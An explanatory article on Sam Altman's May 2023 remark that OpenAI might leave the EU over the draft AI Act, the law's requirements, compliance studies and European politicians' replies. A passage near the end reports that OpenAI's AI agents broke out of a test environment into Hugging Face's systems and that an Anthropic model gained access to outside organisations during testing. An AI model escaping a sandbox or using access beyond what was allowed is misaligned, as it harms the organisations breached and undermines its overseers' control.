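# Sam Altman's May 2023 threat to withdraw OpenAI from the EU over the AI Act

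## What Altman said in London and how he took it back

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told journalists in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act, and would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. European politicians called this blackmail. On 26 May Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, a chatbot released in November 2022, and GPT-4, a more capable language model that followed in March 2023. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that ChatGPT had gained users faster than any previous consumer application and that Microsoft had invested nearly $10 billion in the company. Altman was still describing offices abroad as a future plan, so to "cease operating" in the EU would in practice have meant cutting off Europeans' access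 to ChatGPT.

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. Before it could become law, the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, had to agree on a single text. In this process, each body adopts its own position, and their negotiators then work out a compromise with the Commission's help. Two parliamentary committees approved a draft on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). When Altman spoke in May, the draft therefore still faced months of negotiation. The Act came into force in August 2024.

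The Act imposes stricter duties on more dangerous uses of AI. A high-risk system is one used for a purpose that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights, such as hiring or exams, and its provider must meet the strictest duties short of a ban. General-purpose AI, such as GPT-4, is AI that people can put to many uses. "Foundation model" was the Parliament's term in 2023 for a model trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. Much of OpenAI's quarrel with the draft arose because a chatbot is hard to classify by use, since the same program can help screen job applicants or write a poem.

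### From Washington to Paris

Altman had announced a world tour in April. VentureBeat's *As critics circle, Sam Altman hits the road to hype OpenAI* lists 17 stops, from Toronto to Melbourne, including Brussels. On 16 May, the day after the Toronto stop, he testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He called government intervention "critical" and proposed licensing and testing requirements before companies release models (DW, *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*). When Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do, Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023).

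That request can be reconciled with the London remark eight days later, though the rules Altman welcomed were mostly further off than the ones he objected to. In Washington he wanted controls on the most powerful systems, defined by their capability, and most of those did not exist yet. The EU draft would bind products already on sale. The Verge drew this contrast in an article whose text downes.ca reproduces.

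After the Senate, Altman went to Rio de Janeiro, Lagos and Lisbon, and in the week of 22 May to Madrid, Warsaw, Paris, London and Munich. He met Pedro Sánchez, Emmanuel Macron, Rishi Sunak and Olaf Scholz, the Associated Press reported. He did not go to Brussels, where the law was taking shape. On the day of the London talk, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk* (Kahn, 2023) still described meetings with EU officials in Brussels as planned. By the next day, two people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that Altman had cancelled the visit. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, according to the Inquirer's *OpenAI CEO’s threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash*, which carries the Reuters report. The report gives no reason for the cancellation, and Altman said in London that he had already met EU regulators during the tour, so the cancellation is weak evidence that he was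 avoiding them.

The event on 24 May took place in a full 985-seat auditorium at University College London (UCL), while protesters outside called on OpenAI to stop pursuing human-level AI. On stage, Altman said the right approach to regulation lay somewhere between the European and American traditions, and cautioned against overregulating before anyone knew "what shape the technology is going to be". He made the remark about leaving Europe afterwards. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023) reports that he said it to the audience, but Perrigo, who covered the event for TIME, heard it "on the sidelines" (*OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, 2023). Kahn's long account of the stage talk doesn't mention leaving Europe, which fits Perrigo's version.

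Reports disagree about when Altman spoke at the Technical University of Munich. DW gives the date as Wednesday 24 May, the day he was at UCL. The university's own release, TUM (2023), is dated 25 May and describes the visit as "today", and Reuters also places him in Munich that Thursday. The university's date is more reliable. Altman told the students there that an international framework for AI was "a very good idea" and that work on it should start as soon as possible. While he was in Germany, Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, publicly responded to his London remark.

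On Friday 26 May, Altman tweeted about a "very productive week of conversations in europe about how to best regulate AI!" and said OpenAI was "excited to continue to operate here" and "of course" had "no plans to leave". SiliconANGLE's *Never mind* (2023) dates the London remark to Thursday and the reversal to a day later, but the outlet had earlier dated the remark to Wednesday, and TIME published its story at 18:15 UTC that day. The Verge added the tweet to its article on Friday at 5:29 a.m. New York time (09:29 UTC). Altman therefore reversed himself within about 39 hours of TIME's story, and two calendar days after the remark.

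### The remark in three versions

Most of the later coverage is based on reporting by TIME, the Financial Times and Reuters. Many readers got the Financial Times wording through AP, The Verge and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI could leave EU over proposed AI law* (2023). Reuters published its version in *OpenAI may leave the EU if regulations bite* (2023).

| | TIME, by Perrigo | Financial Times, as relayed by SiliconANGLE and downes.ca | Reuters |
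|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to try | "We're gonna try to comply" | "We will try to comply" | In paraphrase: OpenAI will try before it considers pulling out |
| Leaving | "if we can't, we'll cease operating" | "if we can't comply we will cease operating" | In paraphrase: it might consider leaving |
| Complaint | The "high risk" designation; "technical limits to what's possible" | "many concerns"; "The details really matter" | The draft "would be over-regulating"; lawmakers could change the definition of general-purpose AI |
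| View of the law as a whole | "not inherently flawed" | None in the relayed quotes | "we have heard it's going to get pulled back" |

The core of the remark is well supported, because TIME and the Financial Times report it in almost the same words. Both include Altman's promise to try to comply. DW's version of the Financial Times quotation differs slightly without changing the meaning. It has "cease operations" instead of "cease operating", perhaps because the line was translated into German and back.

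The reason for leaving differs between the TIME and Reuters reports. In TIME, Altman's worry was about engineering. The draft might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk, OpenAI would then have to meet the requirements for that class, and "either we'll be able to solve those requirements or not". He also told TIME that the law's "subtle details" mattered. His complaint to Reuters was about policy. He said the draft went too far and that he expected it to be softened. These statements are compatible, and he may well have made them all within a few minutes. But "technical limits" concern what OpenAI can do, while "over-regulating" is a judgement on what the EU should do, so a reader's idea of why the company might leave would depend on which report they read.

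News reports then blurred the condition by paraphrasing it. Altman was quoted as saying that OpenAI would leave if it *could not comply*. Reuters reported on 25 May that he had threatened to leave if the EU "overregulated", and AP reported that OpenAI might leave if the rules were "too tough". The European Conservative's *EU Accuses OpenAI of Blackmail in AI Regulation Feud* said the company might leave if Brussels adopted the Act as it stood. Each of these is a stronger claim than the quotation, because a company can find a law too tough and still be able to obey it. Altman contributed to the confusion by using the word "over-regulating" himself.

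### Threat, warning or truism

The sentence is a conditional, and its grammar doesn't show whether Altman was making a threat, giving a warning, or saying something so obviously true that it told his listeners nothing. It was a threat if he was announcing a harm he could choose not to inflict, in order to change what his listeners did, and a warning if he was pointing to a consequence that would follow whether he liked it or not.

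Altman's statement was partly a truism, since no company may lawfully sell a product that breaks the rules of the market it sells in. But he went straight from failure to comply to complete withdrawal, leaving out the steps in between, such as changing the product or holding back one model while selling another. OpenAI had just made such changes in Italy, where the privacy regulator ordered it in late March 2023 to stop processing local users' data. It blocked ChatGPT there for a few weeks, added privacy measures and restored access in late April. Nor was any departure from the EU close. Malay Mail (2023), carrying an AFP report, noted that the law was unlikely to apply before the end of 2025.

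Reading the remark as a warning means taking "can't" literally. Altman said "we will try" and spoke of technical limits, which he explained in Paris on 26 May. *A conversation with OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman* (adnanelhb, 2023), an attendee's transcript, records his two examples of demands that OpenAI could not satisfy: a guarantee that holds "100% of the time", and a model that nobody can ever jailbreak, that is, trick into ignoring its safety rules. Both examples are fair, because a language model produces its answers by statistical prediction and no developer in 2023 knew how to rule out every bad output. The weakness of this reading is that Altman named a category he disliked, high risk, but never a duty in the draft that OpenAI would be unable to perform. He offered the two examples as things uninformed regulators might ask for, and did not attribute either to the AI Act.

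The case for calling Altman's remarks a threat rests more on the circumstances than on his words. He spoke 13 days after the committee vote and three weeks before the plenary vote, when lawmakers could still change the text. In the same round of interviews, he told Reuters that he wanted them to change the definition of general-purpose AI and that he had heard the draft would be softened. He could have warned about engineering limits without mentioning possible concessions. Nils Rauer, a technology lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons, told Reuters it was "no surprise" that the comments came while lawmakers were working through their proposals. Rauer also doubted that OpenAI would leave, because the single market, with close to 500 million people, was too important to give up. His doubt bears on the threat's credibility but does not show that Altman made no threat, because people often threaten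 to do things they would hate to do.

Taken alone, the quoted sentence is best read as a warning. Alongside Altman's other remarks that day, it also put pressure on lawmakers while the Act was unfinished, and he was experienced enough to know that it would. "Blackmail" is too strong a word for this, because it implies a demand with a penalty for refusal, and Altman did not make OpenAI's presence in Europe depend on a particular amendment in any of the three versions.

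### What the tweet withdrew

In *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe*, Mukherjee and Coulter described the tweet as "reversing a threat", and DW called it a U-turn. The tweet changed Altman's tone much more than his position. He had never said that OpenAI planned to leave, only that it would leave in a certain case. OpenAI could have no plans to leave and still do so if that case arose, and because the law would not apply for at least two years, he gave up very little by saying so. He did not write that OpenAI could comply with the draft, and he did not take back his objection to the high-risk designation or his charge of over-regulation.

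His words in Paris the same day support this. When someone in the audience at Station F, a start-up campus, asked him to clarify what he had said about ceasing to operate in the EU, he answered, "we plan to comply." He added that OpenAI wanted to offer its services in Europe and just wanted to "make sure we're technically able to". Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Says He Plans to Comply With EU Regulation* (2023) reports the same two points from the speech. Altman kept the condition, but he now put the intention to comply first and no longer mentioned what would happen if OpenAI failed.

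Altman later dropped the condition, at least in public. In Berlin in February 2025, with the Act in force, he said that OpenAI would comply and that "the European people will have to decide" on their rules for the technology, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He still wanted to release products in Europe as quickly as elsewhere. OpenAI never left, and in its *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) it welcomed the Commission's steps to ease compliance deadlines.

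## What the draft law required and whether OpenAI could comply

Whether the "technical limits" Altman spoke of were real depends on which draft of the law he meant. The Council had adopted one version in December 2022, and the Parliament's committees had approved another on 11 May 2023. The two versions treated a model like GPT-4 differently.

### The Council's text and the Parliament's

The Commission based its 2021 proposal on the intended purpose of each system. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in June 2020, had no such purpose, so it did not clearly fit the proposal.

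Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the Council's attempts to close this gap. A draft of November 2021 exempted the makers of general-purpose systems and put the duties on whoever used such a system for a high-risk purpose. The Council's May 2022 draft, under the French presidency, would instead have required a company to meet most of the high-risk requirements itself if its general-purpose system might serve a high-risk use. The version of December 2022 kept this principle in a new Article 4b but left the details to the Commission. It would specify how the requirements applied in an implementing act, a kind of secondary regulation, only after consulting, studying the likely effects and considering technical feasibility. Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) called this a contextual approach.

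The Parliament's committees kept the high-risk category for particular uses. They wrote separate duties for foundation models in Article 28b, which applied whatever the model's purpose. They also narrowed the high-risk category by requiring that a system pose "a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Inside Privacy (2023).

Altman's complaint fits the Council's text better than the Parliament's. He objected to the high-risk designation and wanted a new definition of general-purpose AI, the term Article 4b depended on. But he told Reuters that "the current draft" went too far, and two weeks after the committee vote, that phrase would more naturally mean the Parliament's text. The committees had also placed Article 28b in the part of the law on high-risk uses, which *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes led to inconsistencies. A hasty reader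 could have concluded that the Parliament, too, wanted to class ChatGPT as high-risk, and Altman may have conflated the two drafts.

The engineering objection is strong against the Council's text. Boine and Rolnick explain why the high-risk requirements suit a product with one purpose but not one with thousands. The provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks and design them out, which it can hardly do without knowing how the system will be used. It must train on data with the right statistical properties for the people the system will affect, and a tool for marking school exams affects different people from one for screening warehouse staff. It must also reach a high level of accuracy, which means something different for each task. Boine and Rolnick conclude that the provider of a general-purpose system could not meet these requirements in advance even if it wanted to.

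The Council's text did not demand this of OpenAI outright. The Commission had to weigh feasibility when drafting the implementing act, so it might have softened the requirements. A provider could also avoid them entirely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. OpenAI would then have lost customers in fields such as education and recruitment, but it would not have had to switch off ChatGPT for everyone else.

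### Article 28b, duty by duty

The Parliament's text had no such exemption. It imposed seven duties on every provider of a foundation model and added more for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video.

| Duty | What the provider had to do | Main obstacle for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | Show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, with independent experts involved; document the risks that remained | Partly technical |
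| Data governance | Use only datasets whose sources it had checked for suitability and bias | Labour, given the volume of web data |
| Performance and security | Reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life | Technical |
| Energy | Apply standards for reducing energy use and waste | Cost |
| Documentation | Write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies building on the model | Disclosure to customers |
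| Quality management | Run a system to ensure and record compliance | Administration |
| Registration | Enter the model in an EU database, with its data sources, computing power, training time, test results and unmitigated risks | Disclosure |
| Generative AI: illegal output | Build in safeguards against content that breaks EU law | Technical |
| Generative AI: transparency | Disclose that AI generated the content | Partly technical |
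| Generative AI: copyright | Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its use of copyrighted training data | Disclosure and legal exposure |

The technically hardest duties concerned predictability, interpretability (being able to explain how a model reaches its output) and illegal content. A language model generates its answers rather than picking from ones that people have written and checked. Its developers could not trace in any detail how an input led to an output, and nobody can test every possible prompt in every possible context. Retraining can also make earlier test results out of date. For these reasons, Boine and Rolnick call it impossible to make a general-purpose system act only in predictable ways, "for instance always legally and ethically". Altman made a similar point in Paris about guarantees that hold every time.

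But Article 28b required "appropriate levels" of predictability, not such a guarantee. It also required providers to document the risks they could not remove, which makes sense only if its drafters expected every model to keep some. It is less certain how much the word "appropriate" would have helped OpenAI. Boine and Rolnick argue that regulators should not set the level low merely because the industry cannot do better, and that companies should wait to release a system until they can show that it is safe. A regulator who agreed could have demanded more than OpenAI knew how to deliver. The company would then have had fifteen working days to comply before the authority restricted or banned the system.

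The disclosure duties were different, because OpenAI already had most of the information. The company withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction from its March 2023 technical report on the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Both may be good reasons for secrecy, but neither is a technical obstacle to disclosure. The Verge's article, as downes.ca reproduces it, also separated the technical difficulties from the "potential business threats" that disclosure posed to OpenAI.

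Copyright falls somewhere between the two. Developers collected much of their training text from the web, where the owner and licence of a page are often unclear, so a full inventory would have been hard to compile. A summary would have been easier, though it could also show rights holders whom to sue. Global Relay presented this clause as the one Altman was objecting to. None of his remarks quoted by TIME, the Financial Times or Reuters mentions copyright, so the link is a guess about his motives.

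### How GPT-4 scored in June 2023

On 15 June 2023, the day after the full Parliament adopted its position, four researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023). They found 22 requirements for foundation model providers in Parliament's text and assessed how far companies already met the 12 that they could judge from public information. Three of the 12 concerned data, two computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment.

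For each requirement they wrote a scale from 0 to 4, so a perfect provider would score 48. They applied the scales to ten providers, each represented by its flagship model. The two lead authors scored every provider separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect, and 0.74 is usually considered substantial. All four authors then settled the final scores in discussion.

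OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 25, or 52%. Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, and BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience research project led by Hugging Face, scored highest, with 36. Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha each scored below a quarter of the maximum. Most providers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing. The draft required providers to explain why they could not mitigate the risks that remained, and none of the ten did.

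The pattern of the scores matters more to Altman's claim than the ranking. Developers that released their models openly and those that kept control of them largely had opposite strengths and weaknesses. The open developers did well on data and computing resources, where EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, earned 19 of 20 points. The others did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 earned 11 of 12.

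Bommasani and colleagues argued that compliance was feasible. They took the higher of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each of the 12 requirements, for a total of 42 points, almost 90% of the maximum. OpenAI could therefore have gained 17 points by matching BigScience wherever BigScience scored higher. They judged that many providers could reach the high 30s or the 40s through "meaningful, but plausible, changes", and that much of the work was small compared with building a model. They also answered the commercial objection that a company helps its rivals if it alone discloses, arguing that a law would make the rivals disclose too.

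A combined score shows that somebody had already done each thing well, but not whether one company could do them all at once. BigScience had documented its data publicly from the start, while OpenAI would have had to reconstruct or release records it had kept private. Still, a company can publish the amount of computing power used in training and keep control over who uses the model. OpenAI's obstacle to meeting these 12 requirements was mostly its own policy of secrecy.

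The test is much weaker evidence about compliance with the rest of the law. The researchers left out a few of the most substantive requirements because they could not check them from outside, and they acknowledged that their scores understate the difficulty of meeting all 22. Many of the 12 they scored concerned transparency, so even a perfect score would have shown little about whether GPT-4 was predictable enough. The draft did not specify what would satisfy each requirement, so the researchers devised their own scales, and they warned that their reading was not "genuine statutory interpretation". They also did not test the high-risk requirements, which were the ones Altman had complained about. The scores rate public documentation as of June 2023 against a draft that never became law in that form.

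### What the final Act asked for and how OpenAI responded

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, sounded calmer than Altman. The day after his remark, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said he was optimistic that "reason will prevail" and that the final law would be acceptable, Malay Mail reported. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The negotiators dropped the term "foundation model" and set two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI models.

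Every provider in the first tier must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The second tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from very high capability and could spread widely. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) has systemic risk. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, listed GPT-4 among eight models estimated to be above the threshold in August 2024.

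For OpenAI, this was easier to accept than Article 28b on disclosure but harsher on fines. Most of the 25 requirements that Bommasani, Hau and colleagues count concern disclosure, but only the training summary has to be public. The rest goes to authorities or business customers, which removes much of the competitive disadvantage. The maximum fine rose from 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million in the Parliament's position to 3% or €15 million, whichever is greater. The general-purpose duties no longer include a required level of predictability or interpretability, and a general-purpose model does not count as high-risk merely because somebody could use it for a high-risk purpose.

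On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act came into force, OpenAI published *A Primer on the EU AI Act*, in which it said it was "committed to complying" and did not mention technical limits. That September it signed the core commitments of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing for the law. In July 2025, three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose AI took effect, OpenAI announced that it would sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out detailed measures that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance.

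A year later, OpenAI described its own progress in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). It cited the safety reports it publishes with major models, testing by outside experts, and a Frontier Governance Framework that ties its internal procedures to the Code. It had also endorsed a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, while admitting that metadata can get lost and that "no single signal is perfect". This account describes procedures and comes from the company whose compliance is in question. OpenAI published it on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's AI Office gained the power to check compliance.

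From 2 August the AI Office could demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI received a formal request over an incident it disclosed in July 2026, in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which ran a large platform for sharing models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin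 (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's response that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. As of 6 December, the AI Office had not announced any finding on whether OpenAI had met its duties.

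The Act may not cover the Hugging Face breach. It exempts research, and its duties for systemic-risk models begin when a provider places a model on the market. OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the breach as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned that reading in October.

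## How European politicians answered

Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied on 25 May 2023, the day after Altman's remark. Three members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act also responded through Reuters. They disputed different points, and only one addressed Altman's condition for leaving, which was that OpenAI could not comply with the Act.

### What each of them disputed

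Breton wrote on Twitter that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" and accused Altman of claiming that Europe was holding up the rollout of generative AI by "crafting a clear framework". SiliconANGLE quotes more of the tweet, in which Breton added "To the contrary!" and said he had proposed an AI Pact to help companies prepare for the law. He linked to the Financial Times article that quoted Altman, according to an AP report in Courthouse News.

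Altman had not accused Europe of holding up the use of AI in the remarks that TIME, the Financial Times and Reuters quoted. He had called the draft over-regulation and warned on stage against regulating too much too early. Breton may have been answering what he took Altman to imply, since a law that drove ChatGPT out of Europe would hold up its use there, but his tweet did not mention leaving.

Breton also told Reuters that the rules existed for citizens' security and well-being and that "this cannot be bargained", as Rappler reported. He probably meant that a single company could not bargain over the rules, since the Parliament and the Council were about to negotiate the text for months.

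Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian MEP leading the Parliament's drafting, disputed Altman's prediction that lawmakers would pull the draft back. "I don't see any dilution happening anytime soon," he told Reuters, and he invited Altman to put his concerns to Parliament. He added that the new provisions on generative AI were mainly about transparency, which no company had reason to avoid. The text also set levels of predictability and safety, so his description was generous. Altman's prediction was not far-fetched, either. Some lawmakers had first wanted to ban the use of copyrighted material in training and had then settled for making companies disclose it, according to the Reuters report in the Inquirer.

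Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP, conceded that there might be amendments but doubted they would "change the overall trajectory". He also suggested that Altman was trying to push his agenda in individual countries. This had some basis, since Altman had met the leaders of several member states but skipped Brussels, and national governments vote on EU law in the Council.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, said that she and her colleagues "shouldn't let ourselves be blackmailed by American companies". If OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data governance, transparency, safety and security, she said, its systems "aren't fit for the European market". Hers is the strongest of the four replies, because it accepts that OpenAI would leave if it could not comply but denies that Europe would lose by this, since a safety law is supposed to keep unsafe products off the market. Her argument depends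 on the requirements being basic. If no developer could have met a given duty, as Boine and Rolnick argued about the high-risk requirements, OpenAI's failure to meet it would be little evidence of whether ChatGPT was fit for sale.

### Whether "blackmail" was fair

ChatGPT's popularity gave the accusation of blackmail some force. A politician who voted for the Act and then saw the program vanish from offices and universities would have had to explain the loss to voters. Altman did not need to state a demand, since he had told reporters which parts of the draft he disliked and that he expected changes. A company's legal right to leave a market does not rebut the accusation, because blackmailers often threaten to do something lawful, such as revealing an affair.

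Ordinary blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer uses a threat to extract something he has no claim to, usually money. OpenAI wanted changes to a bill that lawmakers were still amending, and anyone may ask for those. The Decoder wrote in *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) that he was "just stating the obvious". Van Sparrentak's use of the word "blackmail" is also hard to reconcile with her own argument, because a threat puts little pressure on someone who thinks the threatened outcome would be right.

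The word "blackmail" overstates what Altman did, but it may have helped Breton, because any later concession to OpenAI would look like giving in.

### Why OpenAI was unlikely to leave

Nils Rauer, the lawyer who told Reuters that OpenAI was unlikely to leave, put the single market's economy at €15 trillion ($16.5 trillion). "You cannot carve out the single market," he said. The figure covers the whole economy, of which OpenAI's sales there were a small fraction in May 2023. It is an upper limit on what the company could later earn there, or would leave to competitors if it withdrew. The Decoder named Google as the competitor that would benefit.

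The penalties in the draft made an early exit look even worse. The draft capped fines for breaking the Parliament's foundation-model duties at 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, and an authority's most damaging option was to ban the system. Leaving would have had the same effect as a ban in every member state at once. OpenAI would have done better to stay, comply as far as it could and argue with regulators about the rest.

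A duty to publish details of training data could have changed this calculation. A company can limit an age check or a warning label to its European service, but competitors and copyright owners everywhere can read what it publishes about its training data. If OpenAI feared lawsuits in America more than it valued European customers, it might have preferred to leave. The size of the European market makes that unlikely, though no public figures from 2023 allow a comparison of the two costs.

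A smaller market has less protection against companies' threats to leave. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that companies might leave the UK if it imposed requirements they did not already meet elsewhere. The paper argues that a "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules beyond Europe, is more likely than a London one because the EU market is larger.

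OpenAI would lose far more by leaving the EU now than in 2023. It reported about 159 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU in April 2026 (Brandstätter, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, 2026). In August 2026, the Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's online safety law (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

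### What happened in Italy

Shortly before Altman spoke, OpenAI had faced a smaller version of the choice between complying and leaving. On 12 April 2023, while ChatGPT was offline in Italy, the country's data protection authority, the Garante, set out its conditions for lifting its order of 30 March. Most of the conditions had a deadline of 30 April (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023).

OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how and why it processed personal data, and to ask users their age. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to rely on consent or "legitimate interest". It also had to let people who had never used ChatGPT object to its use of their data. The authority also wanted a plan for proper age verification, which OpenAI was to introduce by the end of September, and a publicity campaign on radio and television,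 in newspapers and online.

The authority required OpenAI, as one condition, to let people correct false statements that ChatGPT generated about them, or have the data erased if correction was technically unfeasible. This bears directly on Altman's later talk of technical limits, because the authority had already allowed for OpenAI being unable to correct its model.

OpenAI chose to comply with the Italian regulator's demands within about four weeks, and ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April (Chan, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, 2023). The company told the regulator that it had extended its privacy information to users and non-users across Europe, not only in Italy (regulator's statement in Security Affairs, *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy’s demands*, 2023).

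This supports Rauer's view, but it was an easy test. Most of the urgent conditions concerned notices, forms and settings, and none required OpenAI to retrain its model or publish its training data. The case does not show how the company would have responded to a requirement it thought it could not meet.

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for a lack of transparency, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. OpenAI stayed in Italy and challenged the fine in court. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the decision because the authority lacked jurisdiction, without examining the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

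### From Brussels to San Francisco

On 30 May, within a week of the blackmail tweet, EU officials told Reuters that Breton would meet Altman in San Francisco in June for a "working session" on putting the Act into practice, with an in-depth discussion of datasets. *EU's Breton to discuss AI rules with OpenAI CEO in June* (2023) reports that Breton also wanted OpenAI to join the AI Pact and apply the rules early. This agenda fitted his public position because it covered how OpenAI would follow the law rather than what the law should contain.

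Altman was due to meet Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, in Brussels on 1 June. By then he was telling Politico that "we really need an office in Europe", according to TNW's *OpenAI CEO teases European HQ ahead of fresh talks with EU* (2023). Von der Leyen tweeted a photograph from the meeting. Goyal's *EU chief meets Open AI CEO, says 'We must mitigate AI risks'* (2023) reports that she wrote that AI could bring huge progress, but "we must mitigate risks and build trust". The newsletter *What Did OpenAI Do This Week* also quotes her as saying that AI firms "need to play their part".

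Breton and Altman met on 23 June, nine days after the Parliament adopted its position. Altman said he agreed with the EU's approach and praised its "foresight on taking this issue so seriously", according to Gulf News' *Zuckerberg, Altman offer support for EU regulation of AI* (2023), a Bloomberg report. He told Breton that OpenAI looked forward to "offering a European service in compliance with the European market" and to being ready well in advance. Breton tweeted about a "good discussion" that he wanted to continue, notably on watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that people can trace it). The Decoder's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman support EU AI* (2023) reproduces the tweet.

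The Japan Times (2023) wrote that Breton and Altman agreed they were "aligned on regulation", which may slightly overstate their agreement. In Bloomberg's account, Breton used the word "aligned" about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, whom he met on the same trip. Altman praised the EU's general approach, which he had already called "not inherently flawed" in London. He did not say that he now accepted the high-risk designation, and he did not commit OpenAI to the AI Pact, which it joined fifteen months later.

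In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Employees threatened to resign en masse, and he returned within days. While the outcome was still open, Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act together with Tudorache, said the affair showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) reports that he told Reuters rules for the most powerful models had to be enforceable. He spoke just after France, Germany and Italy had agreed to back "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, also saw the affair as a sign of dangerous dependence on a few companies.

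Altman's dismissal showed how quickly the person who made promises to the EU on OpenAI's behalf could lose the power to keep them, though it did not show that OpenAI had broken any. His assurance in May that OpenAI had no plans to leave was one such promise. A statute, by contrast, binds the company whoever runs it.

### Delay as an alternative to leaving

On 7 February 2025, a questioner at the Technical University of Berlin asked Altman about the AI Act. He replied, "We will comply with the law and respect the wishes of the European people," according to an AFP report published by Courthouse News, *OpenAI's Altman warns EU regulation may hold Europe back* (2025). *OpenAI's Altman envisions Stargate-like programme for Europe* (Kuegeler, 2025) quotes him as saying of Europe's rules, "We'll obviously comply with whatever they are."

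But Altman warned that regulation would have "economic impacts that will become societal impacts" and could limit Europeans' access to AI. According to PYMNTS, he also said he would "love" to build a European version of Stargate, the American data centre project, but that this depended on the EU's rules. This was much closer to the claim Breton had rebutted in 2023, that European rules were slowing AI down.

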